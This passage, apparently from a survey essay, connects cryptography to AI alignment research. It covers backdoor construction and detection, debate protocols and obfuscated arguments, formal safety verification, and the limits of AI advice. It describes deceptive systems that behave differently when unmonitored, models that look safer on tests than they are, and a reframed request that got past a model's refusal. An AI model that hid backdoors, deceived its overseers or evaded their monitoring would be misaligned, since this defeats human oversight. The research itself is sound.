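The voting defence can take exponential time. An efficient version exists for any class that an efficient program can learn from random examples. But the class of all reasonably small circuits (networks of AND, OR and NOT gates) has no efficient defence if two cryptographic assumptions hold. One is that one-way functions exist. The other is that an efficient program can obfuscate circuits, which means rewriting them so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two circuits that do the same thing.

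The attacker starts with a circuit that uses a secret key to produce a random-looking bit for every input, and obfuscates the circuit to get f. To make f*, she replaces the key with a "punctured" key, which gives the same bit as the original on every input except the trigger and reveals nothing about the trigger's bit. She then hard-codes the opposite bit for the trigger and obfuscates the resulting circuit.

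To prove that the defender can't tell f from f*, Christiano and colleagues consider a third circuit, which has the punctured key but the correct bit. This circuit computes the same function as f, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable to the defender. It differs from f* only in the bit for the trigger, and the punctured key doesn't reveal which bit is correct. An efficient program that won the game noticeably more than half the time would therefore break one of the assumptions. This is a proof by reduction, like those for encryption schemes.

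The defender in this game always has a particular input to examine. That makes her task easier than judging a model on its own, where some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions, as Goldwasser and others proved in 2022.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a punctured key, but trained networks are already hard to understand, so Christiano and colleagues treat obfuscation as a possible problem for detecting deception. They also suggest that developers could get around it by using their access to the whole training process, just as a defender with the original key could easily find the trigger.

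The construction also requires the attacker to build the function herself. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a backdoor cannot have this kind of protection if information about its trigger rule enters training only through the labels of examples. Any training run that installs the rule is also a way to learn it, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker can learn the rule by repeating the run. In tests on four language models, a rule with a simple secret key was easy to install and to reconstruct. When the key made learning the rule as hard as solving a relative of the learning with errors problem, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

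This is mildly encouraging, because ordinary training also works from examples. But Kaneko assumes that the defender has correctly labelled examples of triggers, and a deceptive system might provide none until it acted.

### A defence that looks inside

Decision trees allow a faster defence that doesn't involve learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. The defender counts the tests and reports a backdoor if there are too many.

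Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, inputs are random bit strings, and the backdoor changes fewer than one output in 2⁶⁰. If f reads k bits of the trigger and f* reads m, then f and f* also give different outputs on every input that matches the trigger on those bits. At least one input in 2^(k+m) matches, so k + m must be more than 60, and at least one of the trees reads more than 30 bits. The original tree, f, does this for fewer than one random input in a million, because it has at most 1,000 leaves. So if the defender receives f* and the trigger, she will almost certainly see f* read more than 30 bits.

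Christiano and colleagues call a defence of this kind mechanistic, because it relies on how the function computes its answer. They think such a defence might work better against deceptive alignment, since it could detect the calculation a system uses to infer that training is over, but they have few examples of mechanistic defences.

One idea for detecting backdoors in logical formulas was to look for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs. Thomas Read, playing the breaker, found a formula with a backdoor on a single input in which every gate receives every combination at least one-eighth of the time. Anyone can check this counterexample with a few lines of algebra, unlike most of the stories about the SmartVault.

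### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor she cannot detect. In its example, a tax office buys a fraud detector from a dishonest contractor. The contractor sells tax evaders small changes to their forms, such as "133 E 64th St." for "133 East 64th Street", that make the detector approve the forms. Randomised smoothing, a defence that takes a vote over noisy copies of an input, doesn't help, because the contractor can corrupt every input near the target input.

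Their method is based on random self-reduction, the trick from lattice cryptography of answering a specific question by asking random ones. Suppose the correct output for a pair of numbers (a, b) is the remainder of 3a + 2b on division by 101. The contractor's program is right on 99% of pairs but has a backdoor at (10, 20). The office can get the correct output for that pair as follows:

1. It picks a random pair, say (64, 7), and adds it to (10, 20) to get (74, 27).
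2. It runs the program on both new pairs, and gets 4 for (64, 7) and 74 for (74, 27).
3. It subtracts 4 from 74 to get 70, which is correct, since 3 × 10 + 2 × 20 = 70.

Each of the two pairs is completely random on its own, so the contractor can't have prepared for it. Both outputs are right at least 98% of the time, and the office can make errors rarer by repeating the process and taking the most common result. The office never learns whether (10, 20) had a backdoor, and it doesn't need to know the numbers 3 and 2, only that the rule has this form. The researcher Or Zamir compared this approach to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

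Goldwasser and colleagues proved versions of this for tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, and for a class that includes shallow decision trees. Their proofs assume nothing about the contractor's model that the office can't check, but they do assume that the task has a simple structure. Nobody has shown that detecting tax fraud has such a structure, let alone honesty. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work for real models.

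In ARC's game, the attacker chooses the task and the trigger is random, whereas in Goldwasser and colleagues' game, the task comes from nature and the attacker chooses the input. Each game gives the defender a different advantage, but a defender is unlikely to have either against a deceptive AI system, which would choose when to misbehave in tasks with no known simple structure.

### What the theorems left out

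The formal game gave ARC's researchers results that outsiders can check and build on, as Kaneko did. It also let them prove, as the informal game had not, that no efficient defence covers every small circuit. Researchers now know they need either a narrower class of circuits or more information about how the model was made.

But the formal game begins with an original function f, and the defender only has to notice a departure from it. The SmartVault's owners have no honest reporter to start from, and the human simulator isn't a damaged copy of one. The theorems also don't cover whether an output is true. The formal game leaves out the hard part of the 2021 problem, which was to connect the calculations inside a network with things people care about, such as the diamond.

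ARC later returned to those calculations. According to *ARC progress update* (2025), ARC's theoretical work advanced faster in 2025 than at any time since 2022, mostly because the researchers had adopted a more concrete goal. They want to estimate a network's average behavior more accurately than they could by running it on random inputs. If a system caused a catastrophe once in a billion uses, a million random tests would miss it 99.9% of the time.

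Calculating a network's average output can be more accurate than estimating it from samples. Suppose one unit computes 3a + 4b and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise, where a and b are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then 3a + 4b is also normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, so the unit's average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. An estimate from 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.3.

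ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* applies this idea to simple layered networks, passing an approximate distribution from layer to layer without running the network on any input. For wide networks with random weights, the estimates are significantly better than sampling. The basic algorithm dates from 2022, but the researchers found the details that made it accurate only after they changed their goal. Trained networks, which are the ones that matter for safety, are a harder case.

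The researchers conjecture that a method of this kind can always do at least as well as sampling. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, suggests that the conjecture could formally define what it means to understand a network. ARC's *Competing with sampling* says that people need not be able to follow the explanation, which may be as large as the network itself. An algorithm would read it and produce the estimate, so nobody would have to translate the network's calculations into human concepts, which is where the SmartVault proposals failed.

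In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director calls its research agenda "an ambitious bet". The plan is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and to train it until the estimate is acceptably low. ARC would need an exact function that scores a model's outputs, or states of the world, by how good they are, and *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* includes this function in its list of ingredients. The list also includes, as an optional ingredient, a tool for checking whether an output looks good for the right reasons, which is close to what the SmartVault's owners wanted to know.

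## Debate as an interactive proof

The owners of the SmartVault can't distinguish a real diamond from a perfect fake, and the AI system that runs the vault may have no reason to tell them which one they have. But they could reward a second, equally capable system for pointing out flaws in the first one's plan. This is the idea behind AI safety via debate, the alignment proposal that borrows most directly from cryptography and complexity theory. It builds on interactive proofs, which let someone with little computing power check the claims of someone with a lot.

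### Checking a stronger party

In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a strong prover who may be lying. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true statement, and any prover must have only a small probability of convincing her of a false one.

Suppose Alice knows the factors of 3,233 and wants to convince Bob, who doesn't, that no square leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3,233. Goldwasser and Micali's encryption scheme relied on a fact of this kind. Bob picks a random number, squares it, tosses a coin to decide whether to double the result, and sends Alice the remainder. If he picked 100, he sends 301 or 602. Alice can use the factors to tell whether he doubled it. But if 2 were the remainder of a square, doubling would turn one random square into another, and Alice would have to guess. She would guess right 20 times in a row about one time in a million.

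Adi Shamir later proved that a single prover can do this for every problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the set of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, with no limit on time. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves, because a computer can try every possible game in turn and reuse the same memory.

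Shamir's proof turns the computation into algebra, so it needs an exact description of every step. Nobody can give such a description of how a person answers a question like "Is this clause of the contract fair?", so theorists represent human judgment as an oracle, a box that answers questions without revealing how. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that Shamir's theorem is false for computations that consult an arbitrary oracle. Adding a second prover who competes with the first gets around this problem.

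### A dispute about a million steps

Suppose a program goes through a million payments in order and keeps a running balance. Alice, now an AI system, says the final balance is $52,310, and Bob, another AI system, says it is $52,300. A human judge has time to check one payment.

1. Alice states the balance after 500,000 payments.
2. If Bob agrees with that figure, they must disagree about something in the second half. If he doesn't, they disagree about the first half.
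3. Alice states the balance in the middle of the disputed half, and Bob again says whether he agrees.
4. After about 20 rounds, one payment is left, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Alice and Bob agree on the balance before it and disagree on the balance after it, so the judge checks that payment.

If Alice's total is wrong, at least one half contains an error, and an honest Bob can always choose that half. If her total is right, she can state the true balance every time, and the judge will see that the last payment supports her claim. Without Bob, the judge could only check one payment at random, and would miss a single false payment 999,999 times in a million. The method also works when a step is a matter of judgment, such as whether an expense was justified, because the judge only has to answer that one question.

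Alice can also write down every balance at once and let Bob point to the one he thinks is wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted how many bits the judge then has to read. If the computation is a circuit with a million gates, 23 bits are enough: 20 for the number of the gate Bob names, and three for its claimed output and two inputs. They also proved that for any problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits only has to grow logarithmically with the length of the input. They assumed that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

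### From PSPACE to people

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through debate. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which said the most useful true things. In the paper's example, one system, Alice, recommends a holiday in Alaska, and the other, Bob, recommends Bali. Alice replies that the judge's new passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of passports, but can assess each point once a debater raises it.

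Their theorem replaces the person with an efficient algorithm J, which reads the debate about a question q and outputs 1 if Alice wins. If both sides play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when

∃x₁ ∀y₁ ∃x₂ ∀y₂ … J(q, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …) = 1

This means that Alice can make a statement x₁ such that, for every reply y₁ from Bob, she can make another statement x₂, and so on until J decides in her favor. If Alice makes one statement and Bob never replies, debate covers the problems whose solutions are easy to check. If the number of statements can grow as a fixed power of the length of the question, debate covers all of PSPACE. The proof is two lines long because complexity theorists already knew that every PSPACE problem can be written in this form.

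Irving and colleagues called these arguments "analogies only". In them, the debaters have unlimited computing power and never make a bad move, and J is a fixed algorithm. For real systems, they relied on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and said that only experiments could show where this is true. They hoped that, if it is true, both debaters would be honest at every Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. They also hoped that ordinary training would come close to such an equilibrium. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) notes that Irving and colleagues did not formally analyse the game.

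Another worry about debate is that the judges may be biased. People tend to accept an argument if they already believe its conclusion, so if Alice opens with a popular falsehood, Bob may lose even though his reply is true.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

The PSPACE theorem assumes that Bob can find any mistake, however much computation that takes. An honest Bob who lacks this ability can lose even when he knows that Alice is wrong.

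Suppose Alice claims that a certain number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob can show that it isn't prime without factoring it. For 3,233, for example, he could divide 2³²³² by 3,233. The remainder is 1,581, but by Fermat's little theorem it would be 1 if 3,233 were prime. Alice argues for her claim by dividing the numbers from 2 up to the square root of her number into ten ranges and claiming that none of them contains a factor. If all ten claims were true, the number would be prime.

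Exactly one of these claims is false, and the rules require Bob to say which, but he would have to factor the number to find it. If he guesses wrong, Alice divides the range he picked into ten smaller ones and eventually wins, because every claim about that range is true. For a number the size of a 2,048-bit RSA key, Bob's chance of guessing right at every step is about one in 10³⁰⁸. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either. The judge can't accept Bob's word that the argument has a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a correct argument.

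Beth Barnes described this problem in 2020 and called such arguments obfuscated. They had arisen spontaneously in earlier experiments, so debaters may not need much ingenuity to find them.

### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoided the problem in 2023 by requiring Alice to write out her whole argument in steps small enough for a person to check. Bob names a bad step, and the judge looks only at that one. If the argument has T steps, the number of human judgments doesn't depend on T, and the honest debater needs about T log T computing steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

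Debate can also handle questions on which people disagree. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and leaves one out because of a flaw in its method. She has to state the probability that a person would agree the flaw exists, say 75%. If Bob objects, the judge puts the question to several people, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

This version requires that small errors in these probabilities have a limited effect on the conclusion. If no probability is off by more than x, the chance of reaching the conclusion may change by at most K times x. K can be very large. If a conclusion needs 1,000 separate judgments to come out right, lowering the probability of each from 100% to 99.9% can reduce the chance of reaching the conclusion from 100% to 37%. The number of human judgments the debate needs grows with K², so checking all 1,000 steps of such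 an argument would take fewer judgments than the debate.

Even with K = 1, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' published protocol takes about 20 million samples of human judgment on the disputed step. A more careful analysis might reduce this a lot, but the theorem shows only that the number is constant. This result has the same weakness as the early cryptographic proofs that gave no guarantee for a particular key size.

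Writing the argument is the larger burden. For a big software change, Alice would have to explain every line well enough to answer any objection in advance. She could not use the method at all for conclusions that have no human-readable justification of reasonable length, the ones that worried Christiano and colleagues in their work on latent knowledge.

### Estimating instead of pointing

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to arguments that the debaters expand only where they disagree, but gives Bob an easier job than finding the flaw. Alice divides her claim into parts, Bob states a probability for each, and Alice picks one part and says whether his figure is too high or too low. They then continue with that part. A person judges only the last step. Alice earns more the further Bob's figures are from the truth, provided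 she is right about the direction of his error.

In the example with the ten ranges, Bob can say that exactly one range contains a factor and that he doesn't know which, so he gives each of Alice's claims a 90% chance of being true. If she picks one and says that 90% is too low, she gains 10 points nine times in ten and loses 90 points the rest of the time, so on average she gains nothing. To beat Bob, she would need to know something about the flaw that he doesn't.

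Bob can use the same defence against an honest Alice. Suppose she has a correct proof with 100 steps, all of them necessary. Bob can falsely say that one step is wrong and give each step a 99% chance of being right. Alice knows that every step is right, but she gains only one point by saying so. The protocol therefore guarantees her a useful reward only if her argument is stable. An argument is stable if, for some fairly small number ρ, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing when each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong. For the 100-step proof, ρ is 100. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do, ρ is only 4, because about a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim.

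With d levels of argument, an honest Alice who can answer every part of a stable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. If she answers only a fraction a of the questions correctly, Bob can limit her to a/ρ^(d+1) + η, where he can reduce the margin η by computing more. This upper limit holds even if her arguments are unstable, so instability can make debate useless but does not let a dishonest Alice win.

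The computation Bob needs grows in proportion to q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², where q is the number of parts at each level, d is the number of levels and n is the length of the question. With three parts, three levels and η = 0.01, n is multiplied by about 138 million. With ten parts, 2^(3q) alone is about a billion. Bob may need much less in practice, but the theorem doesn't show this. The proof also uses the correct answers to construct Bob, so it gives no way to build him, and he would have to be found through training.

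Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that if training reaches an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob gives his best response, Alice answers nearly all questions correctly. The questions are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, so this is an average-case guarantee. A system that was honest on all but one question in a million would come very close to the best possible score, and the remaining question could be the one where it could do harm. Debate began as a worst-case idea, but this theorem would not rule out the kind of rare, deliberate failure that ARC studied as a backdoor.

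The main theorem was also wrong when it first appeared, because of how the paper defined stability. Three other researchers found and fixed the mistake and are now co-authors of the paper. By contrast, the 2023 researchers used a computer program to check a version of their main result about uncertain judgments.

### Doing without the honest debater

Debate requires one honest debater. If both systems come from the same flawed training, they might both argue for the wrong answer. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) therefore returns to a single prover. Other researchers had proved that no single-prover method can work for every computation that relies on human judgment, so the paper's method covers only robust computations, whose result stays the same if a small share of the human answers are wrong.

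*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) made this more efficient by letting the judge rewind the AI system, which a judge can't do to a person. The judge saves the system's state, asks a question, then restores the saved state before asking the next one. The system has no memory of the earlier questions, so it can't adjust its answers to fit them.

Suppose Alice claims a result that depends on a million human judgments but would stay the same if up to 10% of them were wrong. She first fixes a list of the answers she says people would give to each question. A few questions about her calculation, with rewinding, show whether the result follows from the list. If it follows but is false, more than 100,000 of the answers must be wrong. The judge picks 44 questions on the list at random and puts them to people, which gives a 99% chance of finding a wrong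 answer.

In general, the judge needs about 1/ε human judgments, where ε is the share that may be wrong without changing the result. An honest prover's work is roughly proportional to the length of the original computation. The guarantee holds against a prover with unlimited computing power, but a system that can leave itself notes outside the saved state could defeat it.

It also requires no hardness assumption. Guan and colleagues consider this an advantage because AI systems are now attacking such assumptions. They cite preprints from October 2026, still under review, that claim to disprove a well-known conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve, and to use this result to attack elliptic-curve cryptography much faster.

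Robustness excludes some of the most important cases. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors motivated their 2023 work with contracts in which one misplaced comma cost millions. A random check of 44 clauses will probably miss a single bad clause among ten thousand, whereas an honest Bob could point to it. A dangerous plan may likewise contain only one harmful step.

### Experiments

Irving and colleagues tested debate in 2018 with pictures of handwritten digits. An honest player named the true digit and a liar named a false one. The players took turns revealing pixels to the judge, a small neural network. With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of digits correctly. When the players chose the six pixels, it sided with the honest player 88.9% of the time, or 74.4% if the liar did not have to commit to a digit in advance.

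Later experiments used language models. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, report that in 2024 experiments debate helped when the judge could not see the text in question, but helped less when the judge could see everything. They also describe a 2025 comparison by Joshua Engels and colleagues of four oversight games between systems of unequal strength. Debate had the highest success rate, but success rates fell in all four games as the stronger system improved.

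Elasky and colleagues' own experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. For comparison, the judge also evaluated answers using the proposer's argument without a critic. The scores below are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right and wrong answers.

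| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

In three of the five pairs, judges accepted wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points. The changes in the other two were small and could easily be chance. In those two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion instead of checking it. With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis.

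Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, since nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. These results support having a second model criticise the answer, but they provide little evidence about the part of debate that comes from complexity theory, because the theorems depend on many rounds of narrowing down a disagreement.

People may be better judges than weak models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) bases the finding in its title on five experiments with 507 people in total and more than 40 experiments with language models as judges, all about ten scientific and technological discoveries. The design controlled for judges who already knew the answer. Judges who were very confident after a debate were more likely to be right. Elasky and colleagues did find weaker models that benefited from debate, perhaps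 because a judge can check a counterexample to a program for itself, whereas judging a scientific discovery takes expertise.

### From theorems to training

A developer who wanted to rely on these theorems would need three things to be true:

- The judge must answer the final question correctly, or at least without a consistent bias. The 2023 theorem allows for people who disagree, but its authors left open what happens if people are reliably wrong about some questions. Experiments have measured how often judges are right, but on questions with known answers.
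- Training must reach an equilibrium. The 2018 players chose pixels by search, and Elasky and colleagues gave existing models instructions, so neither experiment tested this.
- The question must break into parts that a person can check, and for prover–estimator debate the argument must also be stable. Guan and colleagues confirmed that their digit-recognition task was robust, but they had selected pictures for which it was. The judge in that test consulted the digit classifier about 80 times instead of 67 million, which shows that checking can be cheap but not that a system will be honest.

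In 2025 Marie Buhl and colleagues sketched how debate could support a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough to use. Debate would provide a trustworthy reward, and training on that reward would produce an honest system. The argument also assumes that training converges, that it explores enough possible behaviour, and that obfuscated arguments can be kept out. Irving, a co-author of the sketch, wrote with Brown-Cohen and others that it still "has a lot more holes to fill", including systematic human errors and debaters that hide information in their arguments.

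These studies don't show whether any developer uses debate to train its products. In the July 2026 version of their paper on prover–estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still wrote that the central empirical question was how to apply their results in training experiments with language models.

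## Conditions behind cryptography's success and whether alignment meets them

Encryption had five advantages that may explain its success. Cryptographers could define success exactly, they designed the schemes themselves, hard mathematical problems protected the defender, outsiders published attacks, and people could recover from failures. The other cases had only some of these advantages.

| Case | Exact definition | Designed, not learned | Hard problem helps the defender | Outside attackers | Survivable failures | Result so far |
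|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, including lattices | Yes, since the 1980s | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Protects most web traffic |
| Differential privacy | Yes | Only the training procedure | Not needed | Yes | Yes | Works, but costs accuracy |
| Adversarial examples | Yes, for small changes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Best defence fails on 26% of test photographs |
| Backdoor detection | Yes | No | No, it can hide the backdoor | A few | Yes | Theorems |
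| Debate | Partly | Only the training game | No, it can hide a false step | A few | Yes | Theorems and small experiments |
| Preventing deception by a very capable AI system | No | No | None known | Some | Uncertain | Unsolved |

The row on adversarial examples is the most informative. Researchers had an exact definition, plenty of attackers and failures that harmed nobody, yet they still can't build a secure classifier. They had neither a design they understood nor a hard problem to base security on. Differential privacy provides guarantees without either, by adding noise during training. Failures were survivable in every case that produced a result, so the table can't show how cryptographers would have done if they hadn't been.

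### The missing threat model

Vaikuntanathan asks what access the adversary has, what her goals are and how to measure her success. These questions are easy to answer for a message sent from a café, but much harder for a company that uses an AI system to write software and worries that the system may be the adversary.

In alignment, the adversary is the AI system itself, which is already inside the company. It may be able to read the code that monitors it, and it may have learned from published papers how developers test such systems. Developers have no secret key, but they can try to keep secret which situations are tests. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an experiment in which models trained on descriptions of safety tests refused more harmful requests when tested, so the tests may have made them look safer than they were. It also cites evidence that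 monitoring becomes less reliable when AI agents know they are being watched. The system may also be cleverer than the people who check its work, and they can't compensate by choosing a longer key, as cryptographers can when an attacker has more computing power.

Cryptographers don't need to know what an attacker wants. In the game that defines secrecy, the attacker chooses the messages to be encrypted, so a proof holds whatever the attacker's motive. Alignment researchers could likewise assume that a system wants the worst outcome it can bring about. That assumption would leave developers only trying to contain a system that is already misaligned, whereas training is supposed to determine what the system wants.

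For a narrow harm, the company can define what counts as a win for the system, such as getting any part of a certain file to a computer outside the building. But a system that never touches the file could still write software with a hidden flaw. A definition that covered every harm would have to specify what the developers intended, or what harms people, and nobody has a formula for either.

Goldwasser, who helped define secrecy for encryption, had the same difficulty when she became interested in alignment. In Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), she said "I don't even know what that means" about the phrase "aligning with human values", because human values seem to keep changing.

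Großmann shows why judging a system by its results doesn't help. If an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, people would reasonably have called the system aligned. If transformers later did great harm, a definition based on consequences would make that system misaligned after the fact. He would rather define the target in advance, but people disagree about what it should be, and using AI systems may change what people want.

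These objections apply more to aligning AI systems with human values in general than to Christiano's narrower aim of ruling out systems that strategically deceive people. Cryptographers never had to decide which secrets deserve protection, and alignment researchers might similarly be able to define honesty without deciding which values are right, though they would still have to specify what counts as deception.

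### Shah and Wentworth on proofs

In August 2019 the alignment researchers Rohin Shah and John Wentworth disagreed about whether such definitions exist. Shah had asked in the *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* whether anyone believed that running a powerful AI system without something like a proof of its benefits would almost inevitably lead to catastrophe. Wentworth believed this, but Shah did not.

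Wentworth thought that researchers were missing some fundamental insights into what "aligned" means, and that once they had those insights, a team of experts could reliably complete the proofs in a year or two. He compared this to proving that a program always sorts a list correctly, which doesn't require checking every possible list. A list of a million numbers is in order if each of its 999,999 neighbouring pairs is in order. A programmer who understands this can design the program around it, and the proof then takes little extra work.

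He valued the proofs as evidence of understanding, since developers who can't prove anything about a system probably don't understand it well enough to predict whether it is safe. He did not expect the proofs themselves to make people much safer.

Shah replied that a test looks at one situation, whereas a proof has to cover all of them. He doubted that notions such as "deception", "aligned" and "want" have clean formal definitions. He still thought people could reliably recognise extreme cases, which would make testing easy but leave proofs very difficult.

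They agreed that this depended on "realism about rationality". According to *Something like realism about rationality*, Richard Ngo introduced the phrase in 2018 for the view that intelligence is more like momentum than fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, but biologists have no formula that simple for an animal's fitness.

Shah also asked why AI should need proofs when engineers rely on wind tunnels and crash tests. Wentworth answered that engineers start with a design they understand and use tests to catch mistakes. They also build in safety factors, such as making a beam twice as strong as it needs to be. Nobody knows which quantity to increase in an AI system to get a similar margin of safety.

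Cryptographers can strengthen a guarantee by changing a number, such as by lengthening a key or, in differential privacy, lowering ε. This supports Wentworth's view that safety comes from understanding. His claim that proofs are easy once you have the insights looks weaker, because even an expert like Rogaway made a mistake in his proof for OCB2.

Shah later agreed with Christiano, in the newsletter *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, that researchers usually either solve clean algorithmic problems within ten years or prove them impossible. But he did not think AI risk was a clean problem, because nobody could state it formally without intuitive concepts such as "trying to do something".

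Großmann argues that alignment would be infeasible to verify in general even with an exact target. He cites proofs that checking an alignment property for every possible input is NP-hard for simple networks, and that no program can check one for every system that can run arbitrary programs. He grants that these are worst-case results. They rule out a universal checker, but developers might still build a particular system to pass a particular check, as Wentworth proposed. Similarly, no program can decide whether an arbitrary program sorts correctly, but textbooks contain many sorting programs with proofs of correctness.

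### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, start from the standards for aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices. They argue that developers of equally dangerous AI systems should have to show that their systems are safe, and that experiments alone can't do this. Their framework has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
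- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right.

For example, an AI system might control the flow of water into a tank. In the world model, water enters at no more than 2 litres per second and the valve takes at most 3 seconds to close. The specification is that the tank must never hold more than 100 litres. If a simple program that the AI system can't override starts closing the valve at 90 litres, the tank never holds more than 90 + 2 × 3 = 96 litres. This is true whatever the AI system has learned. But if mud blocks the sensor, the tank may overflow, because the world model doesn't include mud.

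A world model is much harder to write for a system that does more than fill a tank. In an online discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, one critic argued that the world model for a system that writes code would have to distinguish safe code from code that exploits an unknown security hole. Otherwise, a cautious verifier would have to forbid all code. But a model that could make this distinction would probably need to be nearly as intelligent as the AI system. The critic also suspected, with less confidence, that checking proofs about such a model would be unworkable.

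*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* points out that the framework aims for much stronger guarantees than structural engineers get from the models they use to estimate the forces on a bridge. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the framework, has argued that ordinary engineering standards work well enough today but will not be enough once powerful AI systems attack infrastructure. He wants proofs against every attack available to a specified class of adversaries. Engineers could probably specify the adversary for a water tank, but it is much less clear how they would do so for a system that gives people advice.

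The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a programme called Safeguarded AI, under Dalrymple, to develop tools for this approach.

### A security game for AI agents

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems the way cryptographers describe encryption schemes. A system consists of one algorithm that learns a model from data and another that uses the model to answer prompts. A list of permissions specifies whether the adversary can see the model, tamper with its training data or insert text into what it reads. One game tests whether the system does its job when nobody interferes, and another tests whether it withstands an adversary. Villa and colleagues use this framework to prove that existing ways of keeping training data confidential conflict with doing the job well.

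This gives an exact answer to the question about access. To define success, they assume a formula φ that is true if an answer is both helpful and harmless. They accept that nobody can write such a formula for a general-purpose system. For example, an assistant asked when your next meeting is could reply that it comes after your current one, which is correct but useless. Whoever chooses φ also decides what counts as harmless, so if a developer wants users to believe that elephants can fly, a system that tells them so could meet the definition.

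Villa and colleagues define security as protection against malicious actors "other than the model itself". Their framework could help companies compare defences against hackers, but it does not cover a malicious model, which is the adversary that most worries alignment researchers.

### Advice that helps only the defender

In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. When they claimed to be the target and asked what to watch for, it gave them a list with examples, which a bully could use just as well. They wanted to know whether a cleverer answer could help the victim without also helping the bully.

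In one model, a defender and an attacker play a zero-sum game. Both get advice from an AI system that has more computing power than either of them. The system can't tell which of them is asking, so it gives both the same advice.

Suppose a burglar can steal £3,000 through the front door, £1,000 through the back door or £100 from the shed, but gets nothing if the owner is guarding the place he tries. The owner's best plan is to guard the front door on a random three-quarters of nights and the back door on the rest. The burglar then steals an average of £750 a night through either door.

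If the burglar learns her plan, he can easily work out his own. He ignores the shed, because it earns him only £100. He then chooses the probability q of trying the front door so that she loses the same amount on average whichever door she guards:

3,000q = 1,000(1 − q)

This gives q = ¼. In a game with thousands of options, the hard part is finding which ones are worth using. Mattsson and colleagues prove that computing the attacker's best strategy from scratch is "P-hard", which probably means that even a huge number of processors working in parallel can't do it quickly. An attacker who already knows the defender's best strategy only has to solve a set of linear equations, which many processors can do quickly.

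Their main theorem covers almost all games of this kind. It assumes that the attacker can solve such equations, along with any problem the defender can solve. No AI system can then meet all three of these conditions:

- It always gives the defender enough information to compute her best strategy.
- In at least one game, the attacker can't compute his.
- Both of them receive the same advice.

The proof is that if the advice lets the defender compute her best strategy, the attacker can compute it too and then use the equations to find his own. An AI system can meet any two of the conditions, by advising only the defender, advising everyone or saying nothing. The theorem also excludes encrypted advice, which everyone could see but only the defender, who has the key, could use.

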